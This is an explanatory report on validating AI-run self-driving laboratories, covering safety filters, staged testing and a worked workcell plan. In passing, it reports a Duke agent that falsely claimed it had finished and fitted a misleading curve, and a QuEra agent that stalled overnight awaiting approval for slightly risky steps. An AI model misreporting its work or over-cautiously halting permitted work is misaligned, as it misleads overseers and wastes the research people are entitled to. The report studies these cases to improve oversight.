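*Safe-SDL* presents one case as a documented success. An AI planned to inject a catalyst all at once, a simulation predicted that the reaction would reach 300 °C, and the safety software rejected the command. The AI then planned to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper attributes the case to the UniLabOS platform. The case is a useful illustration, but it is weak evidence because the paper does not name the reaction or the equipment and gives no record of the measurements.

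UniLabOS runs real laboratories, but this does not show that the Safe-SDL method works, because the two use different procedures that are both called CRUTD. In *UniLabOS*, the letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations for tracking materials. In *Safe-SDL*, they stand for create, read, undergo, test and do, where "undergo" is a simulation and "test" is a safety check.

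### Dangers inside the limits

Some dangers remain even when every limit works as designed. For example, the heater rule cannot stop a reaction from producing its own heat. Suppose the flask is at 77 °C, where the rule allows warming of 0.3 °C per second, and the reaction is warming it by 0.5 °C per second. The controller can switch the heater off, but the flask will keep getting hotter unless something cools it. Most reactions speed up as they warm, so the heating can accelerate.

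By then it is too late for a limit on the heater to help. The useful limit is on how much reagent is added at once, as in the catalyst example. Choosing that limit requires knowing how much heat the reaction gives off, which may be unknown for a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until experiments provide the figure. These assumptions restrict the AI most when its experiments are most novel, which is a drawback for a laboratory that exists to make new things.

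The rule also fails if the sensor does. If the thermometer sticks at 60 °C, the controller calculates a margin of 20 °C and allows heating at 2 °C per second for as long as the AI commands it. The flask passes 80 °C ten seconds later, while the screen still shows 60 °C. A second thermometer would help, especially one of a different type, as would a check that the reading rises when the heater is on.

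Commands that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. Two pumps that are each allowed to add 60 mL can together overflow a 100 mL flask. In the ion experiment, several channels can feed one laser beam, so the operator has to set a limit on their total power in addition to each channel's own limit. Fifty reagents make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A table of incompatible pairs is feasible, but testing every group of three is impractical, so a short list of permitted reagents may protect the laboratory better than a sophisticated checker.

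A correct command can also be applied to the wrong sample. If somebody swaps two racks, the robot may heat a tube to the temperature in the protocol and destroy its contents. Scanning a barcode on each tube catches swapped tubes but not a tube with the wrong contents. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis in which the machine made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't tell them apart, so the AI continued to the next steps and ended up with a mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake with other chemicals could have been dangerous. The remedy was to add a second measurement that depends on the molecule's structure instead of its mass.

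An experiment can also stay within every limit and still be pointless. At Duke, the agent tried to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines, and repeatedly reported that it had finished when it had only exhausted one approach. It also used a curve that didn't fit the physics, which would have exaggerated the result if the operator hadn't noticed. None of this broke the limits that the safety filter enforces, and Wang and colleagues state that judging whether an experiment makes sense is outside the filter's scope.

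Refusing a command isn't always safe. If a checker rejects the fifth step of a procedure, the first four have already happened, and a flask may be left hot because the step that would have cooled it never runs. Whoever writes the limits therefore has to decide what the equipment does after each refusal.

Limits outside the model can make some of its mistakes tolerable. One example is a laser setting that would burn out a component, because the harm depends on one number that a machine can check. These limits help much less when the harm depends on what is in a tube.

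### When layers multiply safety

Laboratories often answer these worries by adding more layers. Suppose an AI gives a dangerous command in one run out of 100, the simulation misses one such command in 100, and the thermal cut-off fails one time in 1,000. If the three failures are independent, an accident happens in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000

of runs, or one in 10 million. Three rather ordinary layers seem to give a system that would run for thousands of years without an accident.

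Shared causes add to that figure. Let c be the chance, per run, of something that defeats all three at once. The chance of an accident is then roughly

p₁p₂p₃ + c

If c is one in 100,000, accidents are about 100 times more common than the multiplication gives. Making the simulation ten times better would hardly reduce the accident rate, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

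In *Safe-SDL*, the simulation starts from the state the sensors report and the barrier function also uses sensor readings, so one faulty thermometer can cause errors in both, even though the paper calls its layers independent. *Safe-SDL* lists sensor failures that give the system wrong information about the laboratory as one of the main risks.

One way to look for shared causes is to write down what each layer needs in order to work. For a heated flask, the list might look like this:

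| Layer | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Range check | The right limit in the settings |
| Live-state check | The main thermometer, an accurate state table |
| Simulation | The main thermometer, the inventory, a model of the reaction |
| Barrier function | The main thermometer, the heater's relay |
| Thermal cut-off | Its own sensor, its own relay |
| Relief valve | A working spring, an opening of the right size |

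Three of the six layers rely on the main thermometer, so if it gives a bad reading, together they protect little better than one layer would. The cut-off counts as a separate layer only if it has its own sensor and relay. If an installer had connected it to the main thermometer instead, nobody would notice in normal operation.

The relief valve needs no power, software or sensor. *Safe-SDL* recommends such passive devices because they still work if the whole control system fails. But if whoever chose the valve's size used the same wrong estimate of how much gas the reaction produces as the people who built the simulation, the run will pass the simulation and the valve will be too small.

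## Proposed stages of testing before unattended operation

An undersized relief valve can go unnoticed until a run produces too much gas. Laboratories can limit the damage from such faults by testing first on paper and in simulation, then with moving equipment that holds nothing dangerous, and only later with real materials in an empty room. Several groups have published such testing sequences since 2024, though most cover only part of the process from a first script to unattended overnight operation.

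### RABIT: simulation, cardboard and the real laboratory

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia automates organic chemistry with a robot arm, a powder doser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Students write the control scripts, and one missing line can break expensive equipment. For example, the powder doser's glass door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it.

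RABIT is a program that checks each command before it reaches a device. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 rules for laboratories in general and four for the Hein Lab. For example, the arm can't enter a device whose door is closed, and a vial needs a stopper before it goes into the centrifuge. The team drew the rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's own scripts and its researchers. RABIT stops the experiment if a command breaks a rule or if a device's reported state after a command differs from the expected one.

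To test such a program, people have to send dangerous commands, which the arm will carry out if a rule has a bug. The team therefore tested first in a simulation of the arm with the other devices as plain boxes, then on a testbed of two inexpensive educational arms and cardboard or toy copies of the devices, and finally in the real laboratory. Each stage was slower and riskier than the one before, but more accurate.

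The team first broke every rule on purpose, and RABIT caught every violation. This showed that the rules worked as written, but not that they covered the mistakes people make. So a collaborator edited scripts on the testbed as a careless programmer might, and made 16 dangerous changes. RABIT caught 8. After the team improved it, it caught 12 of the same 16, and adding the simulator brought the total to 13. The 12 break down by the damage the bug could cause:

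| Possible damage | Bugs | Caught by the improved rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to the platform, walls or vial racks | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT missed some problems because it lacked information. It couldn't detect whether the gripper was holding anything, so a script that left out the step of picking up a vial ran to the end without one. It also ignored the length a held vial adds to the arm, until a vial hit the platform.

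Another missed fault shows why a laboratory needs both simulation and physical testing. One of the cheap arms silently skipped any move it couldn't compute and went straight to the next position, so it would hit an obstacle if the skipped move was a detour around it. The rules didn't detect this fault, but the simulator did when the team replayed the script. The simulator couldn't handle two arms moving at once or a vial held in the gripper, and the physical testbed exposed faults in both situations.

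These figures don't show how many bugs each stage catches, because all 16 bugs were introduced on the testbed, with the simulator as an addition. In the real laboratory, one researcher tried a series of unsafe commands and RABIT stopped them all, but Wattoo and colleagues don't report how many. The totals of 12 and 13 also overstate the program's performance, because the team had already seen those bugs when it made the improvements. The fairer result is 8 out of 16, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their rates as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in practice.

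RABIT raised no false alarms during the tests. A neighbouring laboratory had stopped using safety sensors because they could malfunction and raise frequent false alarms. To set RABIT up, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team spent another four correcting the description. In one place the researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus, which would have made RABIT protect the wrong location. A laboratory therefore has to test its safety settings as well as its scripts.

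### What passes a software gate

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes Google's VERID, which requires an AI agent's commands to pass in simulation before they go to the robot. VERID keeps a digital twin of a pipetting workcell, a simulation updated to match the equipment's real state, and runs the commands on a copy of that twin first.

In one trial, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. A person reading the code could easily have missed the 0.8 mm difference. The agent mixed the trough's contents with seven tips instead.

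This solution caused a fault that the simulation couldn't show. Mixing coated the insides of the seven tips with dye, which later washed out and left the wells with about 41% too much. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, but its lower reading made it look faulty. To check, the agent repeated the mixing with the first tip dry instead of the eighth. The low reading moved to the first tip, which showed that the pipette's eighth channel was sound.

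In another trial, the robot was meant to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps. It pipetted at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, and for three of the four dyes each step diluted the solution only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold. Even at 1.5-fold per step, the total dilution after 11 steps would be 86-fold instead of about 2,000-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the cause by watching the video. Once the robot kept its tips 1.5 mm above the bottom and mixed across the depth of the well, each step diluted the solution 1.92- to 1.99-fold.

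In both trials the commands were valid and the calculated volumes were correct. As with Tetsuwan's evaporating wells, repeating the runs wouldn't have helped. Food dye in water made the errors visible cheaply, but it would not have shown the foaming that the agent at Genentech couldn't overcome, so a trial with dye can't replace one with the real protein.

ProtoPilot is a system of AI agents that turns a biologist's goal into a procedure and then into a program for a laboratory robot. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 294 tasks in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*. Its gate for generated code checks that the program is valid Python and that its quantities match the written procedure. The gate then exports the program through the robot maker's software, which checks for two items in one slot, volumes outside the pipette's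 range and incompatible containers.

ProtoPilot's programs passed in 96.6% of the tasks, compared with 35.0% for the best general-purpose language model. On a different robot, the Opentrons OT-2, ProtoPilot passed 30 of 34 tasks (88.2%), while the rival tool OpenTrons-AI passed 11.

A pass means that the robot's software accepts the program and that the program matches the procedure. A program that faithfully copies a wrong temperature from the procedure will therefore pass. In the laboratory, ProtoPilot's attempt to build DNA from short pieces failed twice, once when copying the carrier DNA and once when putting the product into bacteria. Later attempts worked after the system revised the procedure. Jiang and colleagues also scored the programs for biological safety, and ProtoPilot scored 87.8%, well below its 96.6% pass rate. The pass rate is best read as the share of programs fit to enter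 the next test.

### One command format for every stage

Testing in stages is less useful if someone rewrites the script between stages. A team might test a heating step in simulation, then make a unit error when rewriting it for the real heater. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that keeps the commands the same. Its control software, OpenSDL, is meant to use one command format for simulated devices, real hardware and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real controllers or devices run with a simulation of the rest of the system. A heater command would give a target temperature and a holding time with their units, and a separate adapter for each device would translate the command.

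Devices that share the format can still behave differently. A simulated heater may reach 80 °C instantly, while a real one takes minutes and overshoots. Zhang and colleagues accept that each device still needs tests of its calibration, delays and physical limits.

The design also handles some faults that range checks miss. Every command carries a key, so the system can recognise a command that the software resends after a dropped connection. The software records "accepted" separately from "completed", because a device may have queued a command without carrying it out. Device descriptions mark irreversible operations, so the software can forbid automatic retries or require a higher level of approval.

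The framework includes a plan for fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause faults to see whether the system detects and handles them. They would move labware out of place, make the gripper slip, stiffen a cap, cut communications and cause overheating. They would report how often the system broke a safety limit, what share of hazardous actions it stopped, how often it blocked normal actions and how long it took to reach a safe state. Zhang and colleagues would also report how much the tests challenged the system.

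Most of this is still a plan. The basic control software exists, but the Lab Action Model (LAM), the AI model meant to direct it, has not been trained. The end-to-end, hardware-transfer and safety results are pending.

An agent can also be tested on old data, without moving equipment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chooses which samples to measure next, within limits a researcher has approved. It can't access the instrument directly or change the limits. In the tests, the agent chose from archived measurements. When it was allowed enough measurements, it found the best condition earlier than a random order would on average. Such replays are safe and repeatable, but random choice is a weak baseline, and the archive contains only experiments that have already been done. Replays also can't show whether the equipment will spill or jam.

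### Broader proposals

A chemist who works on AI for materials has proposed a more general scheme in informal posts. It is one individual's suggestion, not a standard, and no trial of it has been published. The scheme starts from a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Probability

Hazard is how dangerous the product or procedure is, and exposure is how easily the system can get the materials and equipment. Each factor gets a level from 0 (harmless) to 3 (high risk).

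The scheme has three assessment steps. Testers first give the model written scenarios, including some meant to trick it, to see whether it recognises dangers and refuses when it should. They then have it plan a whole workflow in simulation, with incomplete information and induced failures, and reward it for yield or purity to see whether it will exceed the hardware's limits for a better score. The last step is a low-risk task in a real laboratory, such as improving a non-toxic compound's solubility in water over 24 to 48 hours. Testers compare the model's predicted safety margins with the measured ones, and a large gap halts deployment. A later version of the scheme adds monitoring after deployment.

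The steps are sensible, but the formula doesn't fit unattended operation well. Its "probability" factor is how often the system succeeds at a procedure, which suits the risk that an AI will make something dangerous for a person who wants it. A robot that drops half its flasks would score low on this factor, though nobody should leave it alone overnight. The levels are also only ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. A hazard of 3 with an exposure of 1 gives the same product as a hazard of 1 with an exposure of 3, but the two may need different precautions. According to the proposal itself, people can't yet measure the factors on comparable scales.

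The August 2026 roadmap for biology, *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, distinguishes scripted automation from flexible autonomy. Scientists set goals and constraints, and agents help plan and coordinate experiments.

The machine-checkable evidence that instruments would provide under the roadmap won't reveal every fault. An ambiguous protocol may leave no trace in this evidence because the instruments do exactly what the program specifies, so someone has to check before the run that the program matches what was intended. In work such as cell culture, where a failure may show too late, the roadmap's emphasis on verification is a reason to delay unattended operation.

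*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* ranks AI systems as tools, analysts or scientists, in increasing order of how much they decide. The ranking does not cover whether a person is present, so a laboratory may safely leave a tool running a fixed script overnight but keep an attendant beside a scientist-level system that designs its own experiments.

### The sequence the proposals share

None of these proposals contains every stage, but together with the older rules for unattended experiments they suggest the following order.

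| Stage | What people test | Evidence that allows the next stage | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard review | The task, materials and limits on paper | Each known hazard has a safeguard | Hazards nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Commands against a model of the equipment | Bad commands stopped, good ones passed | Anything the model leaves out, such as dye coating a tip |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real controllers with simulated surroundings | Safe responses to false readings, delays and lost signals | Faults in parts that are still simulated |
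| Dry run without samples | Real movements with empty containers | Full runs without a collision or missed pick-up | Spills, clogs and wrong volumes |
| Run with harmless substitutes | The whole workflow with water, dye or similar | Independent measurements agree with the log | Effects of the real materials, such as foam, fumes or heat |
| Attended real run | Real materials with a person present | Enough runs, with all interventions recorded and none urgent | Rare faults, and errors nobody checks for |
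| Fault injection | Detection of staged faults and the response | Every staged fault leads to a safe state without help | Faults nobody staged |
| Remote supervision | An empty room, with alerts to a person | Alerts arrive in time, and no urgent fault needs hands | Faults that raise no alert |
| Unattended operation | Normal work within the operating envelope | No further stage; audits decide whether it continues | Errors that the audits miss |

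Most stages replace a simulated part of the experiment with the real one, first the controllers, then the movement, the liquid and the sample. In the final stage, the laboratory removes the person supervising. When a new fault appears, people can therefore guess that it came from the latest change. If a robot has finished 50 dry runs and starts missing wells when the plates are full, the likely cause is the weight or behaviour of the liquid.

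A hardware-in-the-loop test lets engineers run experiments that would be too dangerous on a full system. An engineer can connect a real heater controller to a simulated flask, feed it the reading of a stuck thermometer and see whether it switches off. With a real flask of solvent, this test could start a fire. But if the relay that cuts the power is also simulated, the test can't show whether the real one has welded shut.

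Here, "dry run" means moving the equipment without samples, but Zhang and colleagues use the term for checking the commands without moving anything. A laboratory that reports dry runs should say which kind it did, because only a run in which the equipment moves can show that a gripper reaches the rack.

Substitutes work best when they share the property most likely to cause trouble, so glycerol is a better stand-in for a thick reagent than coloured water. Harmless materials also let the attendant leave a fault alone and see how the system responds. If a tube of dye tips over, the attendant can watch whether the system notices, retries in the wrong place or carries on. If the tube held a toxic reagent, the attendant would have to step in at once and would not find out.

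Fault injection comes late in the table because it must be done on the complete system, with a person ready to intervene. But laboratories can introduce many of the faults earlier, for example by sending false readings in a hardware-in-the-loop test or removing a plate before a dry run. Late tests should then concentrate on faults that can only be tested in the whole workflow, such as a blocked tip halfway through a run.

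Remote supervision tests the on-call staff and the alert system as much as it tests the robot. A laboratory can send an unannounced practice alert at three in the morning and time the response. If the fault would spoil the samples in ten minutes and the person takes twenty to log in, the equipment isn't ready, however good its alarms are. The person shouldn't watch the cameras all night during this stage, because the laboratory then couldn't tell which faults the alerts alone would have caught.

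Laboratories have to repeat some stages when they change the reagents, the AI model or the equipment. A new reagent calls for another hazard review and probably another run with substitutes. A new version of the AI model calls for new simulations, and if the model controls the equipment live, the results of earlier attended runs may no longer hold. A replacement pump may need only a hardware-in-the-loop test and a check of its dispensed volume by weighing water. Laboratories that update their AI every month will want to automate the early stages, which can run overnight without risk.

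### Two older practices

Drug manufacturers have long approved equipment in stages. *Installation qualification* checks that the right equipment is in place, with the right power supply, software version and calibration records. *Operational qualification* tests the equipment across its permitted range, including the extremes, and tests its alarms. *Performance qualification* checks that it does its intended job repeatedly under normal conditions. For an incubator, a technician would check the wiring and the thermometer's calibration certificate, then measure the temperature at several points in the chamber at its lowest and highest settings, and finally test it in routine use.

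This practice includes a formal rule for changes, which proposals for AI laboratories often lack. Someone who replaces the incubator's controller has to decide which tests to repeat and record the reasons. Operational qualification is close to a test of the operating envelope.

The repeated runs can be weak evidence on their own. Drug makers have long approved processes after three good batches in a row, often no more, yet three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Manufacturers can rely on so few because they keep the process fixed, understand it well and test later batches too. If an AI agent chooses new steps every night, the process is no longer fixed, but a laboratory can still use repeated runs to qualify the drivers, the limits and any fixed scripts. Helleckes and colleagues say regulatory and safety requirements help set bioprocessing apart from other automation,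 so laboratories in that field may have to qualify these parts.

Driverless-car companies removed the human driver more gradually. They tested in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public roads with a safety driver who could take over. When Waymo removed the driver in San Francisco, its own employees rode first and the public later. Employees also rode first when its driverless cars began using freeways, because a good record on city streets was weak evidence that the cars could drive safely at 65 miles per hour. From 2018, California had separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public.

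California required companies to report how often their cars left automated driving, but these reports were hard to interpret because a cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, which makes the same car look worse. Waymo reran these takeovers in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened. Laboratories have the same problem when attendants straighten a plate just in case, and runs with dye are a cheap way to find out what would have happened if they had left it alone.

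Having a safety driver didn't guarantee safety either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response. A laboratory should therefore test what its equipment does after detecting a fault, in more than one situation, because stopping or retreating can also cause harm. California was able to suspend Cruise's driverless permits within weeks because it had granted permission in stages.

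Driverless taxis also have not quite reached the stage in the last row of the table. Waymo's cars can still request guidance from remote staff in uncertain situations, so their operation is closer to remote supervision than to unattended operation as defined here.

### Which proposals people have tried

Teams have used RABIT on a testbed and in one working laboratory, VERID on a workcell with dye and water, and ProtoPilot in real biological experiments. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has worked with archived data. LAM and OpenSDL have not yet completed an end-to-end trial together. The chemist's scheme and the biology roadmap are proposals for others to carry out. None of the published results covers one system through all nine stages, up to routine overnight operation with nobody on call.

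No one has shown that testing in stages makes laboratories fail less often. RABIT and VERID stopped specific commands that would have caused collisions, which is evidence that checking before a run is useful. But neither team compared similar work with and without its checks. A check might prevent some collisions but also lead the people who rely on it to read their scripts less carefully and miss other errors. The low crash rate of Waymo's cars is encouraging, but there is no similar fleet that skipped the stages to compare them with.

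Most AI agents still work under close supervision, so there is little evidence from the later stages. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* cites a study of agents in everyday use, mostly outside laboratories, which found that most agents run only a few steps before a person intervenes.

Zhang and colleagues plan to make the missing comparison by running the same tasks with their safety gate on and off. They would turn the gate off only in simulation or in hardware-in-the-loop tests that have passed a risk assessment, with the physical interlocks still active. If a gate cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a laboratory would need about 430 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

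A working laboratory could get some of the same evidence without switching off anything that protects people. For low-risk steps, such as pipetting dye, a new gate could record the commands it would have blocked but let them run. After a few hundred runs, people could count how many of those commands led to a fault, how many were harmless and how many faults the gate never flagged.

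## A worked validation plan for one laboratory workcell

A dose-response experiment measures a substance's effect at a range of concentrations. It needs a liquid handler to make the dilutions, a plate reader to measure the results and often a robot arm to carry plates between them. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, describes a 2026 trial in which a Carnegie Mellon University team had an AI agent run such a set of machines. The trial is a good starting point for a validation plan because the machines are ordinary and the team staged faults before it ran the experiment.

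### The Carnegie Mellon trial

The machines ran from three computers with incompatible software. The arm's scheduler monitors a folder and reads job files that appear there. The plate reader accepts no commands from other programs, so its driver has to operate the on-screen buttons. noze reports that the team wrote the drivers and coordinating software in about eight hours, and that a vendor usually needs several weeks. Both workarounds introduce new faults. An old job file might survive a crash and trigger an unintended arm movement, and a pop-up window might cover the reader's start button.

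The team staged six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device unreachable over the network and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Digital Trends reports the same result and identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.8.

The agent then diluted a coloured dye, a safe, visible stand-in for a drug candidate. The first series started at 200 micrograms per millilitre. The strongest solutions saturated the measurement, and R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when the curve passes through every point, fell below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate and repeated the series on a fresh one, starting at 100, and the fit was good. According to elmerdata.ai, the team reported no human input at any point and had designed the workflow to let the agent adjust the range. Anthropic confirms the equipment and says the experiments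 ran about three times faster than before, but its short summary doesn't mention the faults or the rerun.

Halving the concentration was probably right for a dye, because a flat top on the curve presumably meant that the reader had reached its limit. But a drug's curve should flatten at high concentrations, where the drug has its full effect, so an agent that applied the same rule could cut off a part of the curve that it needs.

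The trial covers two stages of the general sequence, the run with a harmless substitute and the part of fault injection done before a run starts. All six faults were already present when the system checked, so the trial did not test faults that arise during a run, such as a clogged tip or a dropped plate. If the team tried each fault once, detecting all six is compatible with a system that misses up to 39% of such faults. The trial also leaves out real compounds, a soak test and nights with only a person on call. Running an experiment without human input does not show that it was unattended, because people may still have been watching.

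### An imaginary workcell and its limits

The rest of the plan is an example for an imaginary laboratory. Any threshold without a cited source is an assumption, and a laboratory with more expensive samples or more dangerous materials would need different thresholds.

The laboratory tests compounds that may block an enzyme. The enzyme turns a colourless liquid yellow, so a paler well means a stronger effect. Each 96-well plate has seven rows of test compounds and an eighth row with a reference compound of known strength. Each compound appears at ten concentrations, starting at 100 micromolar and halving each time. The two end columns hold controls. A plate takes an hour, and the workcell runs ten plates between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m.

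Software fits this curve to each row:

activity = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (x/IC50)^h)

Here x is the concentration, "top" is the enzyme's activity without the compound, "bottom" is its activity when the compound has its full effect, and h sets the curve's steepness. The goal is to find the IC50, the concentration at which activity has fallen halfway from top to bottom.

A curve can fit well and still give the wrong IC50. If a dilution error leaves every well used for the curve at half its recorded concentration, the curve keeps its shape and R², but the software reports an IC50 twice the true value. The reference compound would reveal this error if it affected the whole plate.

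The operating envelope keeps the possible harm small. The workcell stands in an enclosure whose door interlock stops the arm. It handles only listed compounds in water with a little solvent, and nothing infectious, flammable or highly toxic. It has no heater and holds at most 200 mL of liquid, above a tray that can hold all of it. Fixed scripts move the plates and liquids, while the agent reads the results and chooses among permitted actions.

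The laboratory has to assign several roles before the first overnight run. elmerdata.ai suggests settling who signs off the research question and the method, who controls access, who investigates deviations, who has the authority to stop a run and who handles disputes over results. In a small laboratory one person may hold several of these roles, but the person who wrote the scripts shouldn't be the only one who can declare them fit for use.

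### What the agent may decide alone

elmerdata.ai separates three permissions that the Carnegie Mellon agent had together: judging whether a measurement is good enough, using up another plate, and changing an experimental setting. A laboratory can grant one without the others. The imaginary laboratory divides the decisions this way:

| Decision | May the agent act alone? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a step | Yes, once | Only steps that move no liquid, such as picking up a plate |
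| Use another plate | Yes | One rerun per plate and two spare plates a night |
| Change a concentration | Yes | Start at 10 micromolar instead of 100 if even the weakest solution blocks more than half the activity |
| Change the protocol | No | The agent writes a proposal for the morning |

The agent can't repeat a dispense because of the risk of a double dose, or of more foam, as at Genentech.

Limiting reruns reduces false positives as well as costs. Suppose a compound has no real effect, but random noise gives each run a 20% chance of producing a curve that passes. The chance of getting at least one passing curve rises to 36% with one rerun and 67% with four. The laboratory therefore keeps the rejected curve beside the accepted one, so a chemist can see that the compound passed on its second attempt.

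Even when an agent has permission to act, software can check its proposals before carrying them out. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, describes a demonstration in which somebody had left labware in the wrong slot. Its scheduler reported the problem, Claude diagnosed it and proposed a fix, and the scheduler assessed the fix before replanning the run. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the division of work is sensible. The imaginary laboratory adds a barcode scan to check that the misplaced plate is the right one.

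At the University of Washington, the agent watches DNA copies accumulate during qPCR and, according to elmerdata.ai, asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher says to stop, the agent halts the reaction and has the instrument cool to 4 °C. Anthropic writes only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, without saying who decides. Asking works well when the researcher is awake and doing other work, but before an overnight run, someone has to decide what happens if nobody answers.

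QuEra's laser project reportedly had no such default. Experiments there sat idle overnight while Claude waited for approval. According to noze, Claude often asked for approval before actions it judged even slightly risky. The team said it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that wasn't cautious enough. elmerdata.ai agrees, but considers the lost night a real drawback when the purpose was to work overnight.

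In the imaginary laboratory, when the agent has a question about a plate, it waits 15 minutes for an answer. If no answer comes, it has the arm seal the plate, park it and start the next one. If the agent has a question about one plate in 20, stopping the workcell for each question would end 40% of nights early. Parking the plates instead delays an average of half a plate a night. Anything that might also affect the next plate, such as liquid on the deck, still stops the workcell.

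### From the first dry run to an empty room

The laboratory sets these conditions before testing starts:

| Stage | Assumed length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run with empty plates | 50 cycles | No collision or missed pick-up |
| Dye runs | 50 plates | Every well within 10% of the intended amount |
| Staged faults, with dye | 10 trials of each fault | A safe response every time |
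| Soak test, with dye | 7 days | No unplanned stop |
| Attended runs with real compounds | 240 plates over 40 working days | At most one spoiled plate and no urgent intervention |
| Nights with a person on call | 30 nights | No fault that needed a person before 7 a.m. |
| Unattended nights | 3 months, then a review | Permission lapses unless somebody renews it |

This takes about four and a half months, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team connected its machines in eight hours. Testing time may therefore determine how soon a laboratory can start unattended work, however fast integration becomes.

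The laboratory bases the 240-plate test on how many spoiled plates it will accept. It tolerates one in 50, because a plate costs about $100 and somebody can repeat it the next day. At that rate, the workcell would spoil at least one plate on 18% of nights. By the 3/n rule, 150 plates without a failure would show that the workcell meets this limit, but a workcell that spoils only one plate in 200 would fail that test about half the time. A test of 240 plates that allows one failure gives the same confidence, and the better workcell passes it about two times in three. The laboratory has to choose the longer test at the start and can't switch to it after a failure.

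Spreading the 240 plates over 40 days also matters because a wrongly mixed buffer can ruin every plate in a session, and one continuous run might use the same good batch throughout. Forty sessions without such a fault show that it affects fewer than about 7% of sessions. That bound is still weak, so a technician runs one dye plate every evening before going home.

A plate counts as spoiled if its results are wrong, even if every machine finished normally. A second, blue dye in the compound solutions lets the plate reader estimate how much the liquid handler delivered to each well. The laboratory first has to check that the dye doesn't affect the enzyme. Neither the blue dye nor the reference compound would reveal a mislabelled tube.

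The laboratory therefore accepts an IC50 only when two plates from different nights agree within a factor of two. For the second plate, staff prepare a fresh dilution from a separate tube and move the compound to another row. If one plate in 50 is wrong and errors on the two plates are independent, both will be wrong in at most one pair in 2,500. The laboratory's repeat measurements have a standard deviation of 0.1 log10 units, so only about 3% of pairs of valid measurements should disagree by more than a factor of two.

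This plan includes too few plates to show that a serious accident is very rare. The laboratory relies on the enclosure, the small volumes and the absence of a heater for that assurance.

### Faults to stage

The staged faults include Carnegie Mellon's six, which testers introduce both before and during a run. A plate reader that goes offline with a plate inside poses a different problem from one that was offline at the start. Testers also press the emergency stop while the arm is moving, since a workcell that doesn't start while the stop is active may still fail to halt a moving arm.

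| Additional fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| An old job file in the arm's folder after a restart | The arm stays still |
| A pop-up window over the reader's controls | The software raises an alert and starts no new plate |
| The wrong plate or tip type | The software refuses to start |
| A blocked tip | The software flags every affected well |
| A nearly empty reservoir | The software flags the wells and doesn't dispense again |
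| A plate that slips from the gripper | The arm stops and the software raises an alert |
| Two swapped compound tubes | The barcode check stops the run |
| An unsealed plate left out for an hour | The software recognises the pattern at the edge |
| A lost network connection | The arm finishes its movement and holds still |

Equipment manuals describe more faults to test. Agilent's *Preparing the diluent and samples*, which gives instructions for serial dilution on its Bravo liquid handler, warns that selecting the wrong labware can cause a collision. Agilent's *AssayMAP Protein Sample Prep Workbench* warns that using different pipette tips, such as filtered ones, will damage the equipment. Testers should introduce both mistakes in simulation or with the motors off, because either could break the machine.

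Patterns across a plate can reveal silent failures. NanoTemper's *Understanding the Individual Plate View* links a full column of odd readings to a blocked tip or a skipped dispense, and odd readings around the perimeter to evaporation or poorly primed dispensing. In the imaginary laboratory, though, each channel of the eight-channel pipette serves one row, and each row holds one compound. A skipped column is easy to spot because it affects all eight compounds at the same concentration, but a leaking channel shifts only one compound's curve and looks like a property of that compound. Moving the compound to another row on the second plate exposes the leak.

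Ten correct responses out of ten still allow a miss rate of up to 26% for each fault. That rate is acceptable for faults that are already uncommon. If tips block on one plate in 50 and the software misses a quarter of those blockages, about one plate in 200 has an undetected blocked tip, and the repeat plate should catch most of these plates.

### The soak test and the person on call

The soak test lasts seven days because some faults depend on the day of the week or on how long the system has been running. Computers install updates on a particular night, login sessions expire, and a building may reduce its ventilation at the weekend. Technicians restock the workcell once a day, as they would in normal use, and otherwise leave it alone. The test needs about 168 dye plates.

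A week without a stop is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because it is compatible with one stop every 56 hours, which would interrupt about one ten-hour night in six. The nights on call provide better evidence because they use real compounds and continue for longer.

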